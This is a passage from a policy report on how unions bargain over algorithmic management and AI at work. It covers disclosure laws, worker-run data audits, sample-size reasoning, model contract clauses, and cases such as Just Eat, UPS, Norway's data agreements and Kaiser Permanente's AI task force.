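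The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A union in Copenhagen that asks a delivery app for its main parameters today has to rely on existing Danish law, data protection law or goodwill. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, but that takes years. The court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. Late laws may also be weak. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to loosen their existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for lowering existing protection, but someone would have to prove in court that a government had done so.

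### Inspection in New South Wales

New South Wales, Australia, addresses this through workplace safety law. Its Digital Work Systems Act became law in February 2026. When software allocates work, a business will have to consider whether this creates a risk of unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or of unlawful discrimination (NSW Parliament, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*, 2026).

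Union officials with a safety entry permit could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, as SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains. The new act will also oblige the business to give them reasonable assistance. This matters because an official looking at a scheduling dashboard without help will learn very little. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the assistance to include system data, explanations of the system's logic and demonstrations of how it allocates or monitors work. A demonstration could show what happens to a roster when one input changes, which none of the European rules clearly require.

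Officials will first need to suspect a breach of safety law. A union whose members were crashing because of impossible delivery times would probably qualify, but not one that only wanted to know how an app sets fares. Officials must also give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. DLA Piper's *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations* reports that a company that refuses to help risks a fine of 607 penalty units, the unit the state uses to set fines.

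The inspection power cannot start until at least a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on its use, and in mid-2026 the regulator was still preparing them. Employers objected to the power from the beginning. Business NSW, the state's main business lobby, complained in *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) that it would give unions access to basic scheduling software and company emails. The definition of the systems covered is very wide, taking in any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The requirement that a system be relevant to a suspected breach should exclude most emails, but the regulator will have to settle in the guidelines how much an official can see of a system that mixes rosters with customer records.

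### Audits that workers run themselves

Workers can also study a system from the outside. In the EU and Britain, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. The company normally has a month to reply, although some drivers have had to go to court for a full answer. A union that collects several hundred drivers' files can look for patterns in the algorithm that would be hard to see in one driver's file.

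Reuben Binns, one of the three scholars who reviewed the draft directive, later did this with colleagues at the University of Oxford, British Uber drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) analyses 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Under dynamic pricing, software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip, and the driver no longer gets a fixed share of the fare. The researchers found that drivers' average hourly earnings, after inflation but before costs, fell from about £22 to about £19. Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%. Drivers also waited longer for jobs, and their pay became harder to predict. Uber disputed the figures.

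The result on Uber's share is more convincing than the one on hourly earnings, because it comes from comparing what the passenger paid with what the driver got. Hourly earnings might have fallen partly because more drivers had joined or fewer people wanted rides, and drivers who volunteer their data may be those with the most to complain about. The study also cannot show what Uber's model maximises, but a union could bargain over the company's share of each fare without knowing that.

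An earlier American audit used workers' pay screenshots instead of access requests. In 2020 Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target, was replacing a simple pay formula, $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value, with an unpublished algorithm. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker, and Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, set up a tool that let workers text in screenshots of their pay. The tool extracted the figures and showed each worker what the old formula would have paid. More than 200 workers sent in over 5,600 screenshots. About 40% of these workers were earning at least 10% less than before.

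Because the old formula was public, Calacci could calculate what every order would have paid under it and did not need a comparison group. The method depends on having that formula, so a union has good reason to save the old rules before a new system arrives. Workers who join a platform that never published a formula cannot use the method.

The Platform Work Directive should make such audits easier where governments put it into law. Workers will be able to have the data they generate, including ratings, sent directly to a third party such as their union in a machine-readable format. Platforms must also give workers a private channel to contact one another and their representatives, which matters because colleagues may never meet. Representatives can request average hours and earnings for people who work regularly through the platform to check whether their volunteers are typical.

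### How much data is enough

Suppose a union suspects that an app offers fewer jobs to riders who often refuse orders. For each job that a rider could have taken, because she was free and close enough, the union records whether the app offered it to her. Assume the true rates are 45% for riders who often refuse and 50% for the others. With 200 suitable jobs a week, this would cost a rider ten offers. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of observations needed in each group:

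n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. If the app treated both groups alike, the test would wrongly show a difference about one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5-point gap if it exists. A union that finds no difference may therefore have missed a real one by chance. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a 2.5-point gap takes about four times as many observations.

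A busy rider might have 1,560 suitable jobs in two months, but she could not answer the question from her own records. She belongs to only one of the groups. She sees the jobs she is offered but not those that went to someone else, so she cannot work out her own rate. The formula also assumes independent observations, but hers resemble one another because they all come from the same bicycle, neighbourhood and habits.

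Statisticians correct for this resemblance by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per rider and ρ measures how alike one rider's observations are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.02 and 40 observations per rider, the multiplier is 1.78, so the union needs about 2,780 observations in each group, or 70 riders. At the same ρ, a single rider's records can never carry more information than 50 independent observations (1/ρ), however many years she keeps them.

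A union with 140 willing members could collect this in a few days. It could also fill in some of the missing offers. If two members are waiting outside the same restaurant and one gets the job, the union knows that the other did not. The union would still need the company's logs for jobs that went to non-members.

Even a solid gap would not prove that the app penalises riders for refusing jobs. Riders who refuse a lot may work in quieter districts or at worse hours. Some may refuse because the app was already sending them poor jobs. The gap could also arise because a rider who lets an offer run out for 30 seconds cannot receive another in the meantime. And if the union tests twenty groundless suspicions at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm.

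A small experiment would rule out some of these explanations. Volunteers could toss a coin each week and refuse a fixed share of orders if it lands heads. The union would then compare each rider's heads weeks with her tails weeks, in the same district and on the same bicycle. Volunteers would lose income in the weeks they refuse orders, so the union might have to compensate them. It would also have to count the seconds lost to unanswered offers separately.

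Imperfect evidence can still be useful in negotiations. A careful estimate of the gap gives a union a much better argument for seeing the company's logs, and if the company thinks the gap has an innocent cause, it can use those logs to show it.

### Trade secrets, privacy and technical staff

Companies usually object that their algorithms are trade secrets. This is a reasonable objection to handing over source code or a trained model, which a rival could copy, but a much weaker one to disclosing an objective or the weights in a score. A competitor would gain little from learning that deliveries counted for 45% of Foodinho's score in Florence. Companies also worry that workers will manipulate a system they understand. That is a serious concern for software that detects faked locations, but it makes less sense for a performance score, which is supposed to change what people do.

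Where information really is sensitive, representatives can agree to keep it confidential, as works councils in several countries already have to. Courts can also examine it while keeping it confidential. The Platform Work Directive requires governments to let judges order the disclosure of confidential evidence. In 2023, a Palermo court ordered a delivery company to give unions information about its system. But representatives who are not allowed to tell members what they have learned will find it hard to explain why they settled for a particular clause.

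Privacy is a problem for unions as well as employers. A pooled file of courier trips can reveal where riders live, when they were ill and which customers they visited. A union that holds such a file takes on legal duties to protect it, and a leak could expose members to their employer. The union can avoid most of the risk for many questions by removing names and customers' addresses, rounding locations to the district and deleting the raw files once it has its results. Employers can do much the same with logs, so privacy is seldom a good reason to refuse to share them altogether.

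The shortage of technical staff may be the hardest of these problems to solve. The sample-size calculation is first-year statistics, but someone also has to clean the files, reconstruct the missing offers and notice that the company changed its formula in March. Few local unions employ anyone who can do this. An outside expert helps for a few weeks, and the directive doesn't require platforms with 250 workers or fewer to pay for one. It probably makes more sense for national federations to hire analysts and share them among local unions. Uber and Glovo operate in many cities, so a method that works on one city's data should need only modest changes to work on another's.

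## Choosing the terms

Once negotiators know roughly what a system does, they have to decide what the agreement should say about it. Most clauses on AI promise notice, training or a place on a committee. Fewer limit what the software can do to staff, and hardly any state what it should optimise.

### What American union members report

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) describes a survey in which the polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. The members saw a list of six duties that a contract might place on an employer that tracks staff with electronic or automated tools: to give notice before introducing a tool, explain how it will use the data, limit what it collects, let workers see the data, let them correct it, and let them dispute decisions that rely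 on it.

About 38% said that their contract contained at least one of these duties, and 42% did not know. Notice was the most common, at 23%. The report's summary lists access to data as the least common, but in its detailed results the least common is the right to correct data, at 12%. Among the 985 members who remembered their union's last negotiation, 13.0% reported a right to access data and 11.9% a right to correct it, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix*.

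These figures measure what members believe, which may differ from what their contracts contain. Because so many members answered "don't know", the true share with a clause could be well above 38%. It could also be lower if some members mistook a company policy for a contract term.

About 20% of members reported one or two of the duties and 18% reported three or more, so nearly half of those with any protection thought they had several. The share reporting at least one clause varied widely between unions. It was 54.5% in the Service Employees International Union and 17.4% in AFSCME, which mainly represents state and local government staff. Surprisingly, reported clauses were more common in older contracts. Of members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier, 51.5% reported one, compared with 36.0% for 2024 and 2025. The older group had only 158 people. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that the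 difference arose simply because these members had had longer to learn what their contracts contained, since the pattern varies by type of clause.

Members also rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that they understood the tracking tools at work and that they had meaningful input into how their job used technology. Each extra clause was associated with ratings 0.21 points higher for understanding and 0.31 points higher for input. These differences shrank to 0.15 and 0.21 after adjusting for demographics, industry and union.

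Hertel-Fernandez says the results are not causal, so they do not show that the clauses gave members more influence. A member who follows union business closely will probably know more about both her contract and her employer's software. A strong union may win clauses and also give its members a say in other ways. The regressions also seem to count the 42% of members who did not know what was in their contract as having no clauses, since they leave out too few people to have excluded that group. That would widen the gap, because well-informed members would be compared with a group that includes many uninformed ones. A better test would survey the same people before and after their union won a clause, and compare them with similar workers whose union was still negotiating.

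Clauses on notice and the right to correct data were associated with a greater sense of influence, but clauses limiting data collection were not. This may be because a limit can work without anyone noticing it. A driver whose employer never installed a camera has no notice to read and no form to fill in. If so, a sense of influence is a poor guide to which clauses protect people best.

### What the agreements themselves contain

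The best count for Europe comes from Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, in *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*. In 2023 they surveyed 148 representatives of unions in UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions. Of the 90 who answered the questions about bargaining, 20% had a collective agreement dealing with AI and 69% had none. The most common reason for having none was that talks on AI had only just begun. Twelve said it was not necessary yet or they had other priorities, and seven said the employer had refused to discuss it.

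The researchers also collected 31 agreements and analysed 30 of them. Of these, 22 covered training on new AI tools and 18 covered union involvement in introducing technology. Only three covered the use of AI to monitor staff, and one covered its use in recruitment, organising work or assessing workers. Half of the 30 came from Spain and eight from Germany, so they cannot represent Europe as a whole. But the researchers were looking for agreements with AI terms, so it is more striking that almost none had rules on assessing workers.

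The pattern is similar in the United States. Kresge drew the Berkeley Labor Center's inventory of more than 175 agreements from a review of over 500 contracts. The inventory is a collection of examples, so the two numbers don't give a reliable rate. Kresge's earlier survey of contract language, *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (2020), traces technology clauses back to the 1940s, when some let a union block a new machine. By 2020, the right unions most often had was advance notice.

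Clauses on AI are spreading fastest where the work itself is at risk. MediaPost's *Fair AI* reported AI language in more than two dozen contracts of the NewsGuild, the journalists' union within the Communications Workers of America (CWA). NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* later reported more than three dozen, and CWA's *It's in Your Contract* reported 58. By July 2026 there were between 85 and 90, the NewsGuild's president told Axios. But the total combines very different terms. It includes both the Politico clause that the union enforced in arbitration and a contract for technology staff at the New York Times, who struck for eight days and won a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence".

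None of these sources counts clauses on a system's objective. Three of the six duties in the American survey (notice, explanation and access) give workers information without changing the system. Limits on data collection affect the system's inputs, and the rights to correct data and dispute decisions are forms of review. In the European sample, an objective for scheduling or rating software would most naturally appear under the heading for organising work or assessing workers, which has one agreement.

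Individual clauses exist at all five levels. The examples below come from news reports, the NewsGuild, and *Digital tools, artificial intelligence, and algorithms*, a collection of contract language from Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions. Nieman Lab reported one of them, a rule at MinnPost, a non-profit news site in Minnesota.

| Level | Example | How a breach would show |
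|---|---|---|
| Use | A Korean transport and public-service union's ban on equipment that records how staff move and work (Public Services International) | Someone finds the equipment |
| Objective | A promise at the games company ZeniMax that AI will support workers and not replace them (Axios) | Hard to prove without a measure of "support" |
| Inputs and limits | A British employer's rule that its vehicle cameras do not record sound (Public Services International) | A union steward checks the setting |
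| Review | MinnPost's rule that a person edits and fact-checks all AI-generated content (Nieman Lab) | The editing history shows no human editor |
| Consequences | The New Republic's rule that AI may not lead to layoffs or lower pay (NewsGuild) | Staffing and pay records, if the cause is clear |

The ZeniMax promise comes closest to an objective, but it states a purpose for AI in general. A rule about spreading busy hours among riders, by contrast, would specify what a particular system should maximise.

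### Just Eat's committee on algorithms

Just Eat's Spanish delivery company signed an agreement with the country's two largest union federations, CCOO and UGT, in December 2021. The company was too new to have elected staff representatives, so the unions negotiated an interim agreement through a mediation service. The text is in SIMA-FSP's *Acta de acuerdo* (2021).

The agreement's article on algorithms repeats the disclosure duties in the Riders Law and gives examples of the inputs the company must disclose for riders: type of contract, contracted hours, preferred times and previous days off. These examples show that the parties had real scheduling software in mind. The agreement does not require the company to disclose how much each input counts or what the software optimises, and it exempts legally protected information about the algorithm. A cautious company could withhold a good deal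 under that exemption.

The agreement's main addition to the law is a joint committee, the *Comisión Algoritmo*, with two members from each side. It receives the information when it is set up and again whenever the company makes a substantial change. The union members can also ask the person who supervises an algorithm to appear before them. That may be more useful than another document, since they can ask, for example, what would happen to a rider who stopped working Sundays. But the article gives the committee no power to approve or reject anything. A separate joint committee interprets the whole agreement. If it cannot agree, the dispute goes to mediation, and to arbitration only if both sides want that.

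Some terms do constrain the system. Its algorithms may not use data that could lead to violations of fundamental rights, such as a rider's sex or nationality. The ban excludes the obvious inputs but may not prevent indirect discrimination of the kind the Palermo court found at Foodinho. The company also guarantees "a degree" of human supervision, but almost any supervision would meet that standard.

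The best-drafted rule is a small one about chatbots. The company must tell riders whether they are talking to a person or a chatbot, and it may not use a chatbot conversation to punish anyone. If a disciplinary letter quotes such a conversation, the letter is proof of the breach. The company must keep conversations available to staff for three months and then delete them, so a rider who needs one as evidence should save a copy before then.

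In January 2025, the parties renewed the agreement until the end of that year. Just Eat (2025) said in its announcement that the agreement covered more than 2,500 riders and was the only one of its kind for delivery platforms in Spain. The announcement listed higher pay, longer contracted hours and a route to promotion as changes, but did not mention algorithms.

### UPS's prohibitions and IBM's works agreement

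The Teamsters' 2023 contract with the parcel company UPS relies more on prohibitions. It bars cameras that record the driver, and drivers can check compliance by looking at the dashboard. It also restricts dismissals based only on tracking data, except in cases of dishonesty.

The restriction on tracking data is weaker than the camera ban because UPS can still collect the data. If location records suggest that a driver takes long breaks, a manager can follow the van and rely on what he sees. The union can then at least question a human witness. The exception for dishonesty also gives a manager a reason to call a disputed break dishonest when it might have been a mistake.

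UPS and the union have used a procedure for technology that nobody has yet named. According to Kresge, their previous contract, from 2018, provided for a joint committee on technological change and required the employer to outline planned changes. None of these terms specifies what UPS's routing software should optimise. A driver with an impossible route has some protection against surveillance, but would have to look elsewhere in the contract for help with the route.

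In 2020, IBM's German companies took a third approach, a group-wide works agreement on introducing and using AI systems. Brunnerová and colleagues single it out as good practice because its rules are extensive. An agreement about AI systems in general does not lapse when the company changes supplier, and local works councils do not each have to start from nothing. But its reach depends heavily on what counts as AI, so a manager who ranks staff with a simple weighted formula might argue that it does not apply.

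German law fills part of that gap, because the works council's right of consent over monitoring software applies whether or not anyone calls the software AI. An American union that copied the wording of a German works agreement would get neither that right nor the rule that keeps expired terms in force unless it added them.

### Banning a tool or agreeing a procedure

A ban is usually the easiest kind of clause to enforce but the hardest to win. It can also deprive workers of a benefit. The British employer in the table installed forward-facing cameras partly to defend itself against claims after crashes, and the same footage might clear a driver. The union accepted the cameras and won a rule against sound recording, and the company may not change that rule without consultation.

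Bans tend to fail because of their exceptions. The Korean clause allows surveillance equipment for preventing accidents or theft, and an employer could claim that purpose for most cameras. The union has therefore set strict limits on the exception. The employer must first agree with the union on the equipment's purpose, technical details and period of use. It may not use the recordings to assess or discipline staff, and it must remove the equipment when the period ends.

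The Canadian Union of Public Employees has a clause that requires each worker's written consent to electronic monitoring. Consent must be renewed every contract year and can be withdrawn at any time, and the employer may not retaliate against anyone who refuses. This works for software on one person's laptop but is awkward for a camera in a shared office, where one refusal would have to stop the monitoring of everybody and colleagues may pressure the objector into consenting.

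A procedure can cover tools that nobody foresaw, but many procedures only require the two sides to talk, so an employer can comply without changing anything. AFT (2026), a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers, collects recent examples from universities. Brown University must notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and "discuss" them. At Miami University in Ohio, a joint committee for librarians may propose guidelines, which the university "may also consider".

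Heartland's faculty association got firmer wording, which requires the college to disclose vendor contracts, intended functions and data collection rules whenever the joint committee asks. If the college refuses, the union can prove a breach with just its request and the reply. Disclosing a system's intended functions also comes close to disclosing its purpose.

A procedure should also specify what happens if talks fail. Under Norway's basic agreement between the main employers' and union confederations, either side in a company can ask for a local agreement on monitoring. If they cannot reach one, the question goes to the confederations. The basic agreement also requires companies to define what a new computer system is for, and to talk to staff representatives before using it for anything else. This restrains the common practice of buying software for safety or planning and later using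 its data to judge workers.

### Defining AI

A narrow definition can miss the software that harms workers. Many recent clauses cover only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Such a clause would not have covered the points formula Foodinho applied to its riders, which generated no content and which a strict reader might not call AI at all.

A definition can also be too broad. The publisher Ziff Davis agreed to label content in certain publications if AI was used to "create, curate, or modify" any part of it. Read literally, this could include an article whose author accepted a correction from an AI grammar checker. If nearly every article carries the label, readers learn little from it and managers stop taking it seriously.

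Defining the software by what it does to workers generally works better. The Canadian clause applies to "any technology or systems capable of monitoring Employees or their work". A union worried about scheduling could cover any software, including a spreadsheet, that assigns, ranks, rates or pays its members or recommends disciplining them. The parties would then not need to argue about whether the software learns from data. Separate terms for generative AI could still cover the use of journalists' articles or teachers' voices.

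### Deciding when notice is due

Kresge gives the example of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE, which won 165 days' notice of new technology at Marriott. That is long enough to find an expert, study the system and propose changes, but it may be too short if the period starts after the company has signed a contract with a supplier. A notice clause should therefore start the period early in the purchase, such as at the first request for bids or the first trial on staff.

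Contract clauses at Microsoft require the company to notify the union when the introduction of AI "impacts work performed by bargaining-unit employees". The company must judge whether there is an impact before the union knows the system exists. An honest manager could decide that an AI tool for drafting reports affects nobody, and learn otherwise when the team needs fewer people. Requiring notice of every new tool in an agreed category would avoid this, though the union would receive many notices about trivial tools.

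Updates need their own notice rule. Just Eat has to report "substantial" changes, but a cut in one weight from 0.30 to 0.25 may not sound substantial, even though it reversed the order of two riders in the earlier example. The parties could instead agree that before each update, the company will run the old and new versions on last month's data and give notice if more than, say, 2% of riders would have received different shifts. This would require notice of small changes with large effects, but not of cosmetic ones. It will miss an update that badly harms only a few people, so any change to dismissal or suspension rules should require notice regardless of the test result.

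The content of the notice matters as much as the date. Vassar College's 2016 contract with the CWA, another of Kresge's examples, requires a letter describing how operations will change, which jobs and departments the technology will affect, how many people the new work will need and when it will start. For an AI system, the union could ask that the letter also include the system's objective, its inputs and any written instructions given to the model.

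### Principles, limits and layoffs

General principles are easy to agree on because each side can read them its own way. The 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation between the European employers' and union confederations calls for AI systems that are safe and transparent, leave humans in control and follow "the principles of fairness". Such language can help a local union open talks, and the agreement is more detailed on risk assessments. But a rider who gets no Saturday shifts could not use a general principle of fairness to prove how many she should have had.

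Measurable limits can fail too. An employer that must keep average delivery targets below a certain speed can set impossible targets for a few riders and still meet the average. A limit per person prevents that but requires more record-keeping. In the British courier industry, the GMB union and Hermes agreed on a per-person limit in 2019. Brunnerová and colleagues recount that the company had to change its automated payment system so that workers received at least the minimum wage. Above that level, the agreement didn't restrict how the software calculated pay.

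Clauses on layoffs raise a harder problem, which is proving that AI caused them. Eastern Illinois University promised in 2026 not to eliminate union positions through layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. A university that adopts AI tutoring and cuts posts a year later can cite falling enrolment. It can also leave posts empty when people retire, because that is not a layoff. The New Republic's contract closes that loophole by also barring AI from filling vacant positions. To make the cause easier to establish, a union could ask for a clause that presumes AI is responsible if the employer cuts posts within 18 months of introducing AI that does the same tasks, unless the employer proves another cause. Employers will resist this, with some reason, because a firm that is really losing customers would have to defend every cut.

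### How long the terms last

A fixed term gives both sides certainty, and its expiry is usually the union's best chance to strike, but AI can change a lot during a four-year contract. A reopener clause can allow talks before then, but many American contracts forbid strikes until they expire. If the reopener does not lift that ban or send a deadlock to arbitration, the employer can attend the talks and delay agreement. The employer may also use the reopener to demand changes the union does not want.

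Just Eat's agreement contains a reopener that requires the parties to negotiate changes if the company starts delivering much besides prepared food and drink. A similar duty could apply when the company replaces its scheduling system or lets the system make decisions that a manager used to make. The trigger should be an event with a date, because the two sides could argue for months over whether technology has "advanced significantly".

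A trial period is another way to handle uncertainty. Some American contracts guarantee workers' pay while the employer tests new technology, and let the union take problems from the trial to arbitration. The trial gives negotiators results to discuss. The employer may find it hard to give up a system after months of adapting to it, so the contract needs to say that the old arrangements return unless both sides agree to continue.

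### Redrafting a vague clause

Suppose a delivery company and a union have copied the European principle into their own agreement: "The scheduling system shall treat riders fairly." An arbitrator would have to decide what fairness means before looking at a single shift. The parties could replace the sentence with these terms:

1. Busy hours are 19:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.
2. A rider's share is the number of busy hours the company offered her in a month, divided by the number for which she marked herself available.
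3. Among riders in a city who marked at least 20 busy hours, nobody's share may be below 80% of the median.
4. Within five working days of the end of each month, the company gives the union every rider's available and offered hours, under code numbers.
5. For each hour below the minimum, the company pays the rider her normal hourly wage. If it does not supply the figures on time, the arbitrator presumes a breach.

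If the median share is 50%, the minimum is 40%. If a rider was available for 30 busy hours, the company should have offered her at least 12 of them. If it offered her nine, it owes her three hours' pay. The union can show this from two columns in a spreadsheet, without knowing the weights or whether the software uses a formula or a trained model.

These terms also affect the system's objective, at least partly. The company can still choose the rota with the fastest expected deliveries, but only among rotas that give everyone the minimum. Some busy hours will go to slower riders, and some customers will wait longer. The company will want something in return for that, and the union's fastest members may object.

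The terms protect a rider's busy hours only relative to the median. If the company hired twice as many riders, every rider's busy hours could halve without a breach, because the median would halve too. A union that fears this should add a minimum number of hours for each rider or a limit on hiring. It should also require the company to get the union's consent before moving the busy period, because an hour worked later on a Friday night could be worth much less.

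## Joining the decision before a system is chosen

Clauses on a system's objective are rare, partly because the employer has usually decided what a new system is for, and often which product to buy, before it notifies the union.

Suppose a hospital group wants software to guide nurses who advise patients by phone. With product A, calls last 6 minutes on average and 25% of patients ring back about the same problem. With product B, calls last 7 minutes and 5% ring back. If a second call is as long as the first and always resolves the problem, 1,000 patients take up 7,500 minutes of nursing time with A and 7,350 with B. The buyer will choose A if it compares call lengths, but B if it compares total nursing time.

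Before the purchase, staff representatives need only persuade the hospital to put a different measure in the request for bids. By the time the software is in use, the hospital has signed a licence, connected the software to its patient records and given supervisors targets in minutes per call. The supplier may have little reason to rebuild its product for one customer. Representatives can still bargain over how managers use the call times, but the software will keep shortening calls.

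Some call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large non-profit American health-care provider and insurer, describe a similar problem. They complain that monitoring tools and AI put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety (The Markup, *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026).

The drawback of joining early is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, as the British scholar David Collingridge wrote in 1980. Nurses who compared two sales brochures could not have known how many patients would ring back. Representatives who join early therefore also need a trial, with results they can see before the employer commits to a system.

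### Norway's data agreements

Norwegian unions have tried early involvement. In 1971 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had co-invented the programming language Simula. Companies were starting to plan production by computer, and the union had little expertise of its own to judge these systems.

Nygaard and his colleague Olav Terje Bergo first intended to study the systems and report on them. They soon concluded that the union could do little with such reports, and decided that any action the union took because of the project would count as a result. Union members at several workplaces then examined their own employers' systems and worked out what they wanted from them, while the researchers wrote textbooks for union courses.

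The first collective agreements on computer systems, known as data agreements, followed in the mid-1970s. In 1975 the main union and employers' confederations signed a national one. Companies had to tell union representatives about planned systems in language a non-specialist could understand, and early enough for them to comment before management carried out its decisions. Staff could also elect a data shop steward, a union representative who specialised in computer systems and had access to their documentation. A 1977 law on the working environment also gave employees the right to take part in designing the systems that planned their work.

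A data shop steward could read the plans for a scheduling system and object that it would take decisions away from skilled workers. But the national agreement gave stewards no veto, so the company could listen, disagree and go ahead.

Researchers and unions in Sweden and Denmark ran similar projects and found another limit. Local unions could criticise the systems on the market but had few alternatives to propose, because suppliers designed their products for managers. From 1981 to 1985 the UTOPIA project therefore tried to design new technology with the Nordic graphic workers' union. Typesetters and computer scientists built mock-ups of newspaper layout workstations out of plywood and paper, and the typesetters acted out a day's work on them, so they could spot a bad design before anyone had paid to program it. This method became known as participatory design, and software designers in many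 countries adopted it.

Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, who both worked on these Scandinavian projects, argued in *The Collective Resource Approach to Systems Design* (1987) that unions gained knowledge and resources of their own and no longer had to rely on management's description of a system. But Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued in *The Collective Resource Approach* (1994) that the projects and agreements had changed little in ordinary Scandinavian workplaces and had left management's right to decide intact. Kyng replied the same year that they had misrepresented the work.

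The critics seem right about control, since the right to comment on a system did not let workers refuse it. How often their comments changed a system is harder to say, because a company that dropped a bad idea after talking to its data shop steward would have left researchers little evidence. Norway also had strong unions and a government willing to legislate, so employers there had more reason to listen than most American employers do.

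### Kaiser Permanente and the meaning of "inception"

The most ambitious recent American attempt at early involvement is an agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of the company's more than 240,000 employees. The company and its unions have run a labour-management partnership since 1997. An early partnership agreement, still in force, protects staff from layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology. This is probably why negotiators spent little time on job losses in the talks on AI.

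*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) is the fullest account of those talks. The three researchers sat in on the negotiations and the union's caucuses but not management's, so they had to infer some of the company's motives. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in four stages: defining the problem, designing the system, training staff, and helping those whose jobs change. He was therefore not a complete outsider. The company and the Alliance could comment on a draft of the report, which praises the deal warmly but is also frank about the gaps.

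Between May and August 2025, 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times, for two or three days each, and talked for more than 150 hours. They used interest-based bargaining, in which both sides explain what they need and why before they settle on terms. Some small groups used ChatGPT and Copilot to summarise each side's interests.

The hardest question was what it meant to involve workers from a technology's "inception". The union side took it to mean helping to define the problem and compare possible solutions, and several union representatives argued that existing partnership agreements already required this. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of implementation planning, after the company had chosen a product. In the phone example, nurses who joined at that point could discuss how to introduce product A but could no longer ask for product B.

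Managers gave three main reasons for caution. They said that the company had to adopt AI quickly to stay competitive, that technology decisions often involved confidential or financial information, and that regions and departments made many of these decisions separately.

The argument about speed is the least settled. Union representatives replied that late involvement causes delay, because staff discover design flaws after the company has paid for them. They described tools that the company had bought before asking anyone who would use them. Kochan and colleagues give no figures that would show which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on the system. Months of joint review would be a waste for software that drafts appointment letters, but could save money on a system that changes how every nurse in a region works.

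Confidentiality is a good reason to restrict access to bids and prices, but a much weaker reason to keep staff out of defining the problem, which happens before there are any bids. Representatives could also sign the same confidentiality agreements as outside consultants.

Decentralised purchasing is a more serious obstacle. The union side repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools already in use. Managers answered that compiling one might not be feasible, but a hospital that handles patient data needs one anyway. Some managers in the talks did not know who made technology decisions. A company in this position could break a promise of early involvement without anyone at headquarters noticing. One manager warned that the word "inception" would lead to endless grievances, because ideas and pilot projects start in so many places. He had a point about the wording, but the two sides could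 have chosen an event with a date, such as the first request for money or bids.

The negotiators considered giving union representatives seats on the committees that already reviewed technology. Managers objected that those committees dealt with confidential and specialised matters. Managers had at first thought existing procedures were enough, and some privately doubted that the company's joint committees were worth the time. The negotiators compromised on one new national committee and more work for existing local teams.

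### What the task force can do

*AI and Technology* (2025), which negotiators for Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions approved in August, provides for a task force with five labour and five management members. The task force covers technology projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and other large projects if both sides agree. Its members can receive information about planned systems, bring in experts, discuss problems and make recommendations. They can also raise the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline.

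The task force cannot stop a system. The text does not require the company to wait for its recommendations, follow them or explain why it has rejected them. Even on training, where its role is clearest, the task force may only advise the departments that write the training plans. A union that wants to contest a system's effects on staff still has to use local bargaining, which the text expressly preserves.

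The local part of the agreement relies on more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which front-line staff and managers from the same department meet regularly to improve their work. The teams will get training in innovation, and the company will upgrade the database of their projects so that others can see their ideas. This may be the better way to influence an objective, because a team can start from a problem its members have noticed. But the negotiators did not settle who would sort the teams' suggestions. If each team submitted one idea a year, about 67 would arrive every week, far too many for ten people with other jobs. The company also still decides which ideas to pay for.

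A preamble sets out three commitments:

- *Relational care.* AI should support clinicians' judgement and the "professional practice" of staff, and people should evaluate what it produces and be able to step in "as appropriate".
- *Employee voice.* The company will include staff input in the life of a technology, which "may include" identifying the problem it should solve.
- *Ethical use.* The two sides commit themselves to avoiding discrimination and bias and to upholding transparency and accountability. The company will inform the union, "per local practice", of new AI for monitoring productivity or performance.

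Each commitment contains a qualification that came out of the negotiations or could matter in a dispute. Union representatives wanted to protect the right of staff to override an AI recommendation. Managers replied that licensed clinicians already had a legal duty to decide for themselves, but that duty did not help the many Alliance members without a licence. The phrase "professional practice" covers those members, but "as appropriate" leaves open when they may intervene. "May include" leaves the argument over inception unresolved. The paragraph on monitoring sets no deadline for the notice, so the company could arguably give it after signing the purchase contract.

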